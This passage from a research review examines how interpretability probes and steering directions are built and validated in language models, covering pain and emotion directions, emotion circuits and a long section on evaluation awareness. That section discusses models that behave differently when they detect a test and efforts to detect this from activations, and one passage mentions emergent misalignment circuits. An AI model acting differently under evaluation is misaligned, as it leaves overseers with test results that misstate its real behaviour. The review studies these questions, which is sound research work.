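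Sadness was not among the five controls, and its overlap with the free-sentence direction was larger, with a cosine of 0.38. It is the state most similar to the psychological kinds of pain, and nothing in the original contrast was designed to cancel it. Adding sad sentences to the controls would show how much of the direction remains, but adding too many would start to remove grief, which the researchers count as pain.

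### Whose pain?

Tagliabue and colleagues argue that a system must represent a pain-like state as its own, not just as information about someone else, which they call self-relevance. To test for it, they wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user harms the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work. In others, the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. The researchers read the activation just before the reply and standardised the projections within each model, averaging the free-sentence and template directions.

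Harm to the model scored +0.43, the user's suffering −0.60 and neutral conversations −0.35. Harm to the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models. On the fear direction, the order was reversed, with harm to the model at +0.16 and the user's suffering at +0.38. The gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models but only between −0.44 and +0.30 in the word embeddings, so the embeddings did not reproduce the result.

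Users in physical pain, such as those with a migraine or a broken arm, had the lowest score of all, −1.43. Vocabulary may explain part of this, because the embeddings also ranked this category between 16th and 21st out of 21. The low score therefore doesn't rule out that the direction tracks the topic of pain.

The conversations differ in content as well as in who is harmed, since the model receives hostility while the user reports grief or illness. The researchers tried to separate these in several ways:

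- They wrote kind messages addressed to the model, such as praise. These averaged −0.03, well below harm but above the neutral conversations. Being addressed directly could therefore account for about two fifths of the rise from neutral to harm.
- They turned insults to the model into self-criticism by the user, as in "I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot". Scores on the pain direction fell by 0.39 to 0.51, losing about half of their rise above neutral. Scores for fear and negative emotion fell by only 0.10 to 0.22.
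- They swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to reply. Harm still scored +0.46 and the other speaker's suffering −0.52.

The self-criticism test is good evidence that the target of an insult matters as well as its wording. But the role swap suggests that the "self" may be whoever speaks next. Telling the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot also made little difference. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that their tests can't distinguish the model's own pain from the next speaker's.

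Qwen3.5-4B-Analgesia, a public release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, disputes even this much. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), the release argues that the direction is a topic signal with no self-directed component, because first-person and third-person pain give almost the same direction and insults to the model don't register on it. Ferrara's paper is mainly about why models fail to report injected pain, but it also checks these two claims in Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5.

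The first-person and third-person directions had cosines of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.63 in the three models, so they overlap heavily but are not identical. Relative to controls in the same grammatical person, first-person pain sentences projected about twice as far on the pain direction as third-person ones. The pronoun alone can't explain this difference, because projections separated first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, but first-person from third-person control sentences with only 0.58 to 0.63.

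To test insults, Ferrara presented each of 20 hostile sentences in three ways: addressed to the assistant, about to be said to a coworker, and said to the user by their partner. Neutral requests in the same three framings served as baselines. Keeping the hostile words the same makes this a tighter comparison than the original one. At the late layers the directions came from, insults to the assistant scored 4.1 to 9.7 standard deviations above the neutral requests, but the same insults scored even higher when aimed at the coworker or the user.

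Tagliabue told Ferrara that the original team had made this comparison in middle layers, so Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer and repeated the test.

| Model | Layers where harm to the assistant scored highest | Assistant against coworker at the original team's middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 32 | 6.16 against 5.98, a tie |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 28 | 5.85 against 4.50, higher |
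| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 of 64 | 3.61 against 3.60, a tie |

The assistant counts as scoring highest at a layer only if its score exceeded both alternatives by a 95% confidence interval. In the largest model, eleven of the fifteen layers that met this criterion were between layers 8 and 19. From the middle of each network onward, harm to the coworker or the user scored higher than harm to the assistant in most layers, including the last layer of every model.

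These results count against the pure topic account, at least in the three models Ferrara tested, which did not include the one in the release. They also limit the claim of self-relevance. The original experiment shows that the direction distinguishes hostility towards the next speaker from another person's account of suffering, but not that harm to the model matters more than identical harm to someone else. Ferrara found this difference only at certain depths. Both tests are narrow because Ferrara used one set of 20 sentences with one framing per target. Testing many framings per target would show whether the late-layer reversal depends on the target or only on how the coworker and partner scenes are written.

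### What shuffled labels and word counts can rule out

Matched controls rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers think of. Researchers can also estimate how well a probe would do if there were no state to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a check of this kind for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

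| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason researchers favour linear probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

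The method needs some adaptation for psychological states because each label applies to a whole text rather than a word. If researchers shuffle the labels at random and test on new texts, even a powerful probe should score at chance, since nothing it memorised in training would help. A higher score would indicate a mistake in the procedure, such as testing the probe on texts from its training set.

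High selectivity on this check doesn't rule out confounds, although Barez and colleagues treat it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the confound as well as their link to the state. A probe that detected desperation entirely from exclamation marks would have high selectivity, because it would score well on the real labels and at chance on the shuffled ones.

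Shuffling labels within groups can control for a known confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the confound was position, because activations from earlier in the reasoning were more likely to lead to the right answer when copied into another run. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so a control probe could use position but nothing else. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For pain, one could similarly shuffle labels among sentences of the same length.

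A classifier that sees only the text is a harder baseline to beat. It usually uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives rarer ones more weight. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common class.

The baseline can change how impressive a result looks. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations to identify which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The best probe reached 63.6% on held-out descriptions, compared with 10% expected by chance. A TF-IDF text classifier reached 54.6% without using the model, so the activations added nine percentage points. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for types of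 reasoning step. Its probes outperformed a text classifier overall, but the classifier did slightly better on one type that tends to use stock phrases.

When a probe beats a word-count baseline such as TF-IDF, it shows that the model has combined words in some way that the counts miss. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives the example of "not bad", which is positive although "bad" is negative. But the probe may not be detecting the intended state, since a probe that detected sarcasm or injury could beat TF-IDF too. Failing to beat TF-IDF doesn't mean that the model lacks the state either. If the word "desperate" appears in every desperate text and no others, word counts already classify the texts perfectly, and the researchers need texts that express desperation without the word or use the word without expressing desperation.

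## How much does the direction depend on the prompts used to find it?

The controls so far test a direction after researchers have chosen their prompts. Someone else could choose equally reasonable prompts for the same state and get a different direction. Researchers have examined this most closely for evaluation awareness, which here means only that a model's activations or behaviour distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, so several groups have tried to detect the distinction in its activations.

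### Reading a test from activations

The usual probe takes the difference between the mean activations on prompts that announce a test and those on prompts that read as ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. In one of their contrast sets, each question appears twice with opposite answers. For example, a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. They recorded the activations at the answer token.

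The researchers then tested the direction on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark that labels each prompt "testing" or "deployment". They scored each prompt by its average projection onto the direction over all tokens. The test was zero-shot in that the direction came from other prompts, but they used the benchmark's labels to choose the best of 80 layers. The AUROC was 0.816. Directions from their six training sets had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83, so the choice of prompts mattered even within one study.

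Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found their direction using 16 pairs of prompts that say either "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six of their models. But projections onto the direction barely predicted which replies mentioned a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, similarly found that models with higher probe scores were no better at classifying transcripts as tests.

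Steering along such directions has had mixed effects. Nguyen and colleagues saw little change when they steered along their probe direction, while Heidari and colleagues got models to mention more often that they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found only marginal effects from steering one layer, but steering three layers of an 8B model changed its results on three tasks, while random directions did not. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) report in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that the size and sign of the behavioural shift depend on the model and the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual direction into one for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action, which may explain some of the variation.

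Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that probe scores rose with size across 15 models. They left out the Qwen family, which didn't fit the trend, because of concerns that its training data included benchmark questions. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen 2.5 and found no steady trend in it. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

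### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much a direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Noël wrote twelve short paragraphs to place before a task, six presenting it as part of a test and six presenting it as ordinary use. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gives 36 pairs, and each pair yields a direction. The task text is identical throughout, so any differences between the directions come from the framings.

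The score for a direction is the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. An AUROC of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7 because reversing the direction would turn one into the other. The table shows the scores for four Qwen2.5 models on three of the pairs. All three pairs use the same test framing, in which an oversight team watches the session live.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
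|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the agent framing would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one using the chat framing would conclude that it shrinks. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15.

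A correlation over four models could easily be noise. Noël split the scoring prompts into halves and calculated the slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so most of the variation in slope comes from the framings rather than the choice of scoring prompts. But both halves use the same four models, so this agreement doesn't show that model size explains the differences in slope. The correlation of −0.82, for instance, comes almost entirely from the smallest model.

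Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to their prompts. This seems doubtful, because both studies describe a contrast set of 203 questions with opposite answers, apparently the same set, but they tested different generations of models. The experiment shows that a change of framing can reverse the trend, but not that it did so here.

### How far the directions agree

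Noël compared the directions in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The near-perfect agreement between tasks is unsurprising, because the content of the tasks largely cancels, as the topics did in the emotion stories. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the direction from all the tasks. Adding more tasks doesn't cancel the content of the framings, such as a mention of live supervisors.

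Noël estimated that 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 pairs, 39.9% was specific to the test framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. For directions of length 1, the expected cosine between two of them is the share of variance they have in common:

- 0.27 if they share neither framing
- 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67 if they share the test framing
- 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59 if they share the ordinary-use framing

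Of the 35 other pairs, 25 share neither framing with a given pair, five share its test framing and five share its ordinary-use framing. The average cosine over all 35 is about 0.37, as reported. Because that average includes the ten pairs that share a framing, two researchers who independently wrote both framings should expect a cosine nearer 0.27.

That is still far above the chance value, which is below 0.05 in models of this size, so the framings have something in common. Averaging directions helps to isolate it. In an average of all 36, the variance of the parts specific to each framing falls to about a sixth, and the common part makes up about 70% of the squared length, up from 27% in a single direction. But the common part also includes anything else that distinguishes all six test framings from all six ordinary ones, such as a more official tone.

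### Why more prompts help and more items do not

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to work out what the scores measure. The theory divides the variance in a set of scores among individual sources and combinations of sources. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.10 with one prompt, and the scores swap with another prompt. Both models average 0.15, as do both prompts, so neither source accounts for any variance by itself. All the variance comes from the interaction between model and prompt, and which model counts as more aware depends on the prompt. If B instead scored 0.05 higher than A and neither model's score changed with the prompt, the difference between the models would account for all the variance.

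In the four Qwen2.5 models, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The generalizability coefficient turns these components into an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how consistently a study would rank the models if someone repeated it with other prompts and items. For *k* pairs of framings and *n* samples of scoring items, it is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw is the variance from the interaction between model and framing pair, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction between model and items, and σ²_res is the residual variance. The formula leaves out framing effects that raise every model's score equally, because they don't change the ranking.

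With one pair of framings and one sample of items, as in most published work, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited supply of items would raise it only to 0.021. That limit implies that σ²_mw is about 46 times σ²_m, whereas σ²_mi is only about 3.5 times σ²_m. Adding items reduces the contribution of σ²_mi but not the much larger contribution of σ²_mw. Reducing the latter requires more framings, and with unlimited framings the coefficient would approach 0.54.

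*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same problem with simulated data in which language models grade written requests. Agreement between repeated runs with one prompt and one model was high, at 0.91 to 0.94, but this shows only that the same set-up gives consistent ratings. The generalizability coefficient for a single rating was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

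The number of framings needed depends on how much the models really differ. Noël estimates that reaching the conventional target of 0.80 takes about nine pairs if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The differences measured in Qwen2.5 were so small that no number of framings would reach the target unless the researcher also added items.

Arbitrary choices other than wording also affect the score. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring code, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens and how to encode line breaks. When Noël added these versions to the analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. Chaudhary and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, whose score was substantially higher with the default chat template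 than with two alternatives.

### What a direction without the state can score

The prompts used for scoring can also inflate the result. In the benchmark that these studies share, the "testing" prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" to identify testing prompts and "write" and "message" to identify deployment prompts. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe with prompt length (0.584) and special characters (0.598), but these baselines were too weak to support their conclusion that the probe did not simply exploit spurious correlations.

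*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe can track prompt format instead of the intended distinction. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to separate benchmark questions from real users' chat messages. When the chat messages were rewritten as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Giving them an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect. Training the probe on benchmark questions and chat messages in both formats cut the error to 7.2%.

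This second probe may have learned to recognise the source of the prompts. All its ordinary prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of user chats, and none of its test prompts did. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, which a general detector of tests should not do.

A word-count classifier is an unfair baseline for a zero-shot direction because the classifier trains on the benchmark's labels and the direction does not. Noël therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. For each question in Manek's contrast set, Noël randomly chose which of the two answers to label as the "test" version. The resulting direction carries no systematic information about evaluation, but the rest of the procedure, including the choice of the best layer, stays the same.

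Noël ran this check on four Qwen2.5 models with two prompt layouts, because Manek's code contained both and did not record which one had produced the published scores. The uninformative directions reached 70% to 116% of those scores, and exceeded them in two of the eight cases. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the control for one model under one layout and for two other models under the other layout, so no model met that threshold under both.

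An uninformative direction scores so well for two reasons. The score is the same whichever way the direction points and is the maximum over many layers, so chance alone pushes it above zero. The two kinds of prompt also differ along many dimensions, so almost any direction picks up part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.517 for random directions, but they tested these at the layer they had already selected for the real probe. A fair control would also select the best layer for the random directions.

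Because the control scores are high, this benchmark can't tell us how much of a score reflects evaluation awareness, though the real directions may still carry information about it. The correlation between score and model size in the study by Chaudhary and colleagues held up fairly well, falling only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël subtracted the score expected from choosing the best layer. Noël could not apply the stronger check with shuffled labels to that study because it required rerunning models of up to 70 billion parameters.

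### How far the result extends

The figure of 0.8% comes from four models of one family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Noël later repeated the analysis on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, with sizes up to 32 billion. The correlation with size was again positive for some framing pairs and negative for others, although most were positive (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2). The model's share of the variance was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, so the share is commonly low, but the exact figure varies.

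Noël also designed the framings to differ. A less varied set would have produced less disagreement, and nobody has sampled the framings that researchers would write independently. More importantly, the study tests a way of calculating a score and includes no interventions, so it does not settle whether models represent being tested. The steering results with random controls are more direct evidence on that question.

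### Emotion and trait directions from one template

The same problem can affect any direction found with a single template. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built directions for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven prompt formats for each. Directions built from the same data in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this variation arose because activations were recorded at the answer in some formats and just before it in others. On average, all seven formats were about equally effective for steering, so directions with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects.

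Agreement between directions found with different prompts can also be uneven within one model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built directions for one behaviour from four kinds of cue in Gemma-3 12B. Three of the directions had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and the fourth aligned with none of them. A study that used only two of the cues could have found strong agreement or none, depending on which two it used.

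For the emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues varied the topic 100 ways but always asked the same model for short stories with the same instructions, or many items and one framing in Noël's terms. The projection onto emotional passages in other documents is evidence that the vectors aren't confined to stories, but doesn't show how different the "desperate" direction would be if it came from diaries or dialogues. For pain, Tagliabue and colleagues' two wordings gave directions that agreed only partly, so the choice of wording matters there too.

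Researchers could test this more rigorously by writing desperate and calm texts in several formats, pairing each desperate format with each calm format, and reporting the cosine and score for every pair. They could also build the direction from some formats and test it on the others, which would show whether it works on new templates. Holding out stories from the same template mostly tests whether it works on new topics.

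## Which neurons and attention heads produce the direction?

Researchers can use direct attribution to find which components write a desperation direction into the residual stream, since testing the direction across many prompts does not identify them. Direct attribution splits the projection on the direction into one term for each neuron and each attention head.

### Activation times alignment

Let W be a matrix whose columns are the write vectors of one layer's MLP neurons, and let v be a direction of length 1. The alignment of the neurons with v is

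β = Wᵀv

so β_j is the dot product of neuron j's write vector with v. If the neuron has activation g_j, it adds

c_j = g_j × β_j

to the projection. This product is the neuron's contribution.

Suppose the desperate direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Neuron A writes (3, 0), which has an alignment of 1.8 with v, and neuron B writes (0, 1), which has an alignment of 0.8. If A's activation on a desperate text is 0.5 and B's is 2, A contributes 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 to the projection and B contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. B contributes more, although ranking by alignment alone would put A first.

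A neuron can also contribute the same amount to every text, so its contribution doesn't help distinguish desperate texts from calm ones. The table adds a third neuron and activations on a calm text.

| Neuron | Write vector | Alignment | Activation, desperate | Activation, calm | Contribution, desperate | Contribution, calm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
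| B | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron B contributes most to the projection on the desperate text, but neuron A accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two texts. Explaining a state distinction therefore requires multiplying each neuron's alignment with v by the difference in its average activation between the texts. Neuron C separates the texts perfectly, but its output is at right angles to v, so it contributes nothing directly. It could still matter if a later component reads its output and writes v in response, but direct attribution misses this indirect effect.

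The same arithmetic works for attention heads, though researchers often remove each head in turn and measure how far the projection falls. Suppose the projection is 1.0 before an attention layer, and three heads add 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, bringing it to 1.7. Setting the first head's output to zero lowers the projection to 1.1. The fall of 0.6 equals that head's direct contribution, so both methods rank the heads identically when the projection is measured immediately after the layer. They can differ only when it is measured further on, because removing a head can change the outputs of later components.

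*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures this later effect. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers copied one head's output at a time from a misaligned model into the original model, then measured how far the activation at a later layer turned towards the misalignment direction. They tested all 16 heads in every layer before the measuring point and kept the five with the largest effects. They note that the measuring layer is where they could trace the direction, not necessarily where misalignment first arises. Their score is the change in cosine similarity, which can also rise when a head shrinks the rest of the activation without writing anything along the direction.

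Testing heads this way takes a separate run for each one, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects from gradients. Testing heads one at a time can also miss joint effects. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model assembles a word from its pieces. Copying in one head's output closed 17% of the gap between two runs, and copying in two others together closed 7%. Copying in all three closed 39%, much more than the 24% from adding the two results. These heads' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the direction they were moving the activation towards, so a component's output can have a sizeable effect without pointing mainly along the direction.

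### Building emotion circuits in Llama-3.2-3B

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* to trace anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They call the resulting sets of neurons and attention heads "emotion circuits".

Their dataset, SEV (Scenario–Event with Valence), covers eight everyday domains, such as work, housing and travel. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 neutral scenarios for each domain and continued each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, making 480 texts. In one, the speaker organises a brainstorming session and the ideas lead to a successful product launch. The texts could not include explicit emotion words. The researchers ran each text six times, each time with a system prompt such as "Always reply in anger". GPT-4o-mini classified 98.85% of the replies as expressing the requested emotion,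 and the researchers used only those runs.

To find the directions, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the mean over the six runs of the same text. This cancels the content of the text, as subtracting the mean over shared topics did for the emotion stories. They then averaged by emotion, subtracted any remaining overall mean, and scaled each vector to length 1. They repeated this after every attention and MLP sublayer, giving 56 directions per emotion across the model's 28 layers.

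Within each layer, they ranked neurons by average contribution and heads by how much the projection fell when each was removed. The neuron ranking uses only runs for the target emotion, so it could include neurons like B, which contribute about the same amount whatever the emotion.

They tested the rankings on another 480 texts made in the same way. With the emotion instruction in place, they set the top *k* neurons in each layer to zero at the last token and summed the projections over all layers. The total fell steeply when they removed the top two to four neurons per layer, then levelled off as *k* rose to 128. Removing up to eight heads per layer gave a similar curve. Removing random neurons or heads had little effect.

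They also ran the test in reverse, which they call enhancement. They deleted the instruction and shifted each of the top *k* neurons by the difference between its average activation for the target emotion and its average over all six emotions. This avoids much of the problem with neurons like B, which receive almost no change because their activations hardly differ between emotions. The projection again rose steeply with the first few neurons and then levelled off. Heads behaved similarly.

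To combine the components into circuits, the researchers first measured each sublayer's influence on the result. They pushed the sublayer's output slightly along its own emotion direction and measured how far the final activation moved along a reference direction averaged over layers 21 to 25. The sublayer's influence was this movement divided by the size of the push. They allotted each circuit 560 neurons and heads, an average of ten per sublayer. Every sublayer received a minimum share, and the more influential ones received more.

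Finally, they added the emotion differences to a whole circuit while the model answered without any instruction about emotion. They repeated the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doubling the differences for the circuit result. The table gives the share of test replies that GPT-4o-mini judged to have the target emotion, averaged over the six emotions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
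| Instruction in the system prompt | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Steering along the emotion directions | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Adding the differences to the circuit | 99.65% | 66.18% |

In Llama, steering failed mostly on surprise, which it produced 67.71% of the time, while the circuit produced it every time. In Qwen, steering worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for the four negative emotions. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist these. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the circuit produced disgust every time but anger only 18% of the time.

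The circuit intervention worked better than steering in both models, but that may not be because of which neurons and heads were chosen. In Llama, steering changed the residual stream in layers 11 to 20, while the circuit intervention changed components in all 28 layers, each by an amount measured separately for that component. Adding the same kind of differences to 560 random components and judging the replies would show how much the selection matters.

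### Emotion or instruction?

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, the six runs of each text differ only in the emotion word in the system prompt, so the directions may partly represent that word or the instruction to follow it. This weakens the researchers' argument, in a summary for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, that differences in activations "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself" because their inputs contain no emotion words.

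Results from the early layers support this suspicion. After the researchers cancelled the content of the texts, a linear probe separated the six emotions perfectly at the first layer (layer 0). Since the last token is the same in all six runs, the first attention layer must have brought in information from the emotion word in the system prompt. The model has done very little processing by then, so the probe is more likely to be detecting a trace of that word than a plan for an angry reply.

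Directions from later layers could represent something closer to the emotion of the coming reply. In the raw activations, the emotions formed visible clusters only from layer 9 onward, and by layer 12 anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear. But the words for these emotions also have related meanings, which could explain this arrangement.

Successful steering also doesn't show whether a vector represents an emotion or an instruction to express it, because a vector that represented "reply in anger" should also produce angry replies when added to the activations. The same applies to the circuits, because the added differences come from runs with the instruction. The 99.65% figure is a substantial result that shows that changing these components can reproduce the instruction's effect, but it doesn't show that they also produce emotion that arises from a situation.

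One could test this by running the same dataset's positive and negative outcomes without an emotion instruction. If the "sadness" neurons also respond to what happened to the speaker, they should contribute more after a bad outcome than after a good one. Directions taken from stories, such as those of Sofroniew and colleagues, would be another check, because the model reads a depiction of the emotion without being told to express it.

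### Why the projection had to fall

The ablation results have a different problem. Wang and colleagues selected neurons for their contribution to a direction, removed them, then measured the projection on the same direction. In the toy example, removing neuron B lowers the projection by 1.6 whatever v represents. One could choose a random direction, rank the neurons by their contribution to it, and sharply lower the projection by removing the top few. Removing random neurons would change the projection little, because their contributions are mostly small and the positive and negative ones tend to cancel.

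The random controls therefore confirm that the ranking finds neurons that write the direction, and the new texts confirm that these neurons also write it in other scenarios. Both results could hold even if the direction were unrelated to emotion. Summing the projections over layers also magnifies the fall, because what a neuron writes at layer 5 stays in the residual stream and can be counted again at every later layer.

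Still, the shape of the curve is informative, because the arithmetic doesn't require a few neurons to dominate. A few neurons seem to dominate in Llama, but less so in Qwen. The table shows how far the summed projection fell in Qwen. The figures for the chosen neurons are averages over the six emotions.

| Neurons removed per layer | Fall with chosen neurons | Fall with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
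| 2 | 143 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 214 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 376 | 1.3 |
| 128 | 632 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 807 | 41.7 |

There is no plateau, although Wang and colleagues describe this as the same pattern as in Llama. The first four neurons per layer account for about 27% of the fall at 512 per layer, and every doubling after 16 adds 80 to 96 points. The top few neurons each have a much larger effect than the rest, but hundreds of others together produce most of the direction.

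The evidence for the top-ranked heads is weaker in Qwen. Removing the top-ranked head in each layer lowered the projection by 107 on average, while removing a random head in each layer lowered it by 129. Removing eight heads per layer lowered it by 512 for the top-ranked heads and 323 for random ones. Apparently, removing almost any head disrupts the signal in Qwen. Enhancement showed a clearer difference, raising the projection by about 43 when applied to one top-ranked head per layer, compared with 1 for a random head.

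Wang and colleagues also conclude that emotions have their own neurons but share attention heads, because the neurons in different emotions' circuits overlapped by only 5.6% and the heads by 45.4%. These figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads and 8,192 neurons per layer, so two random sets of ten from the same layer would share about 42% of their heads and 0.1% of their neurons, if overlap means the fraction of one set that is also in the other. By that definition, the head overlap is close to chance and the neuron overlap is far above it, so the evidence of sharing is stronger for the neurons.

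Judging the model's output after an ablation would avoid the circularity. For anger, researchers could leave the instruction in place, remove the anger neurons, and count how many replies are still angry. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran such a test on models that process images and text. Removing the heads it had identified for anger made the output match that emotion much less well, while removing the same number of random heads made almost no difference. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) measured a model's output scores in a number puzzle. Direct attribution indicated that certain heads lowered the scores of digits already present in their part of the grid. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages weakened the suppression, consistent with the attribution.

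### The sentiment neuron

Earlier work mostly selected neurons for how well they discriminated between emotions, without considering what those neurons wrote. In the best-known example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, which predates the widespread use of transformers, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. The network read text one byte at a time and stored what it had read in 4,096 units. One unit followed the sentiment of the review so closely that a threshold on it alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the unit at +1 made the network generate mostly positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it generate mostly negative ones. The researchers concluded that this unit represented almost all of the sentiment information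 in the network.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, showed that this conclusion went too far, because the rest of the network also held most of the information about sentiment. They deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's input and retrained it. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and it rose slightly on another set of film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random group of 100 units, and most were more accurate on the Stanford reviews than the sentiment neuron.

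The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier, not from the network while it generated text, so they didn't measure how much the network relied on it. Radford and colleagues showed that changing the unit can change the generated text, which remains true even if many other units also encode sentiment.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, directly compared the neurons that encode a property with those the model uses. They studied grammatical properties such as gender and tense in a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the model's representation of a word. They ranked these coordinates in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by how much each improved a probe that assumes normally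 distributed activations, and by the difference in means.

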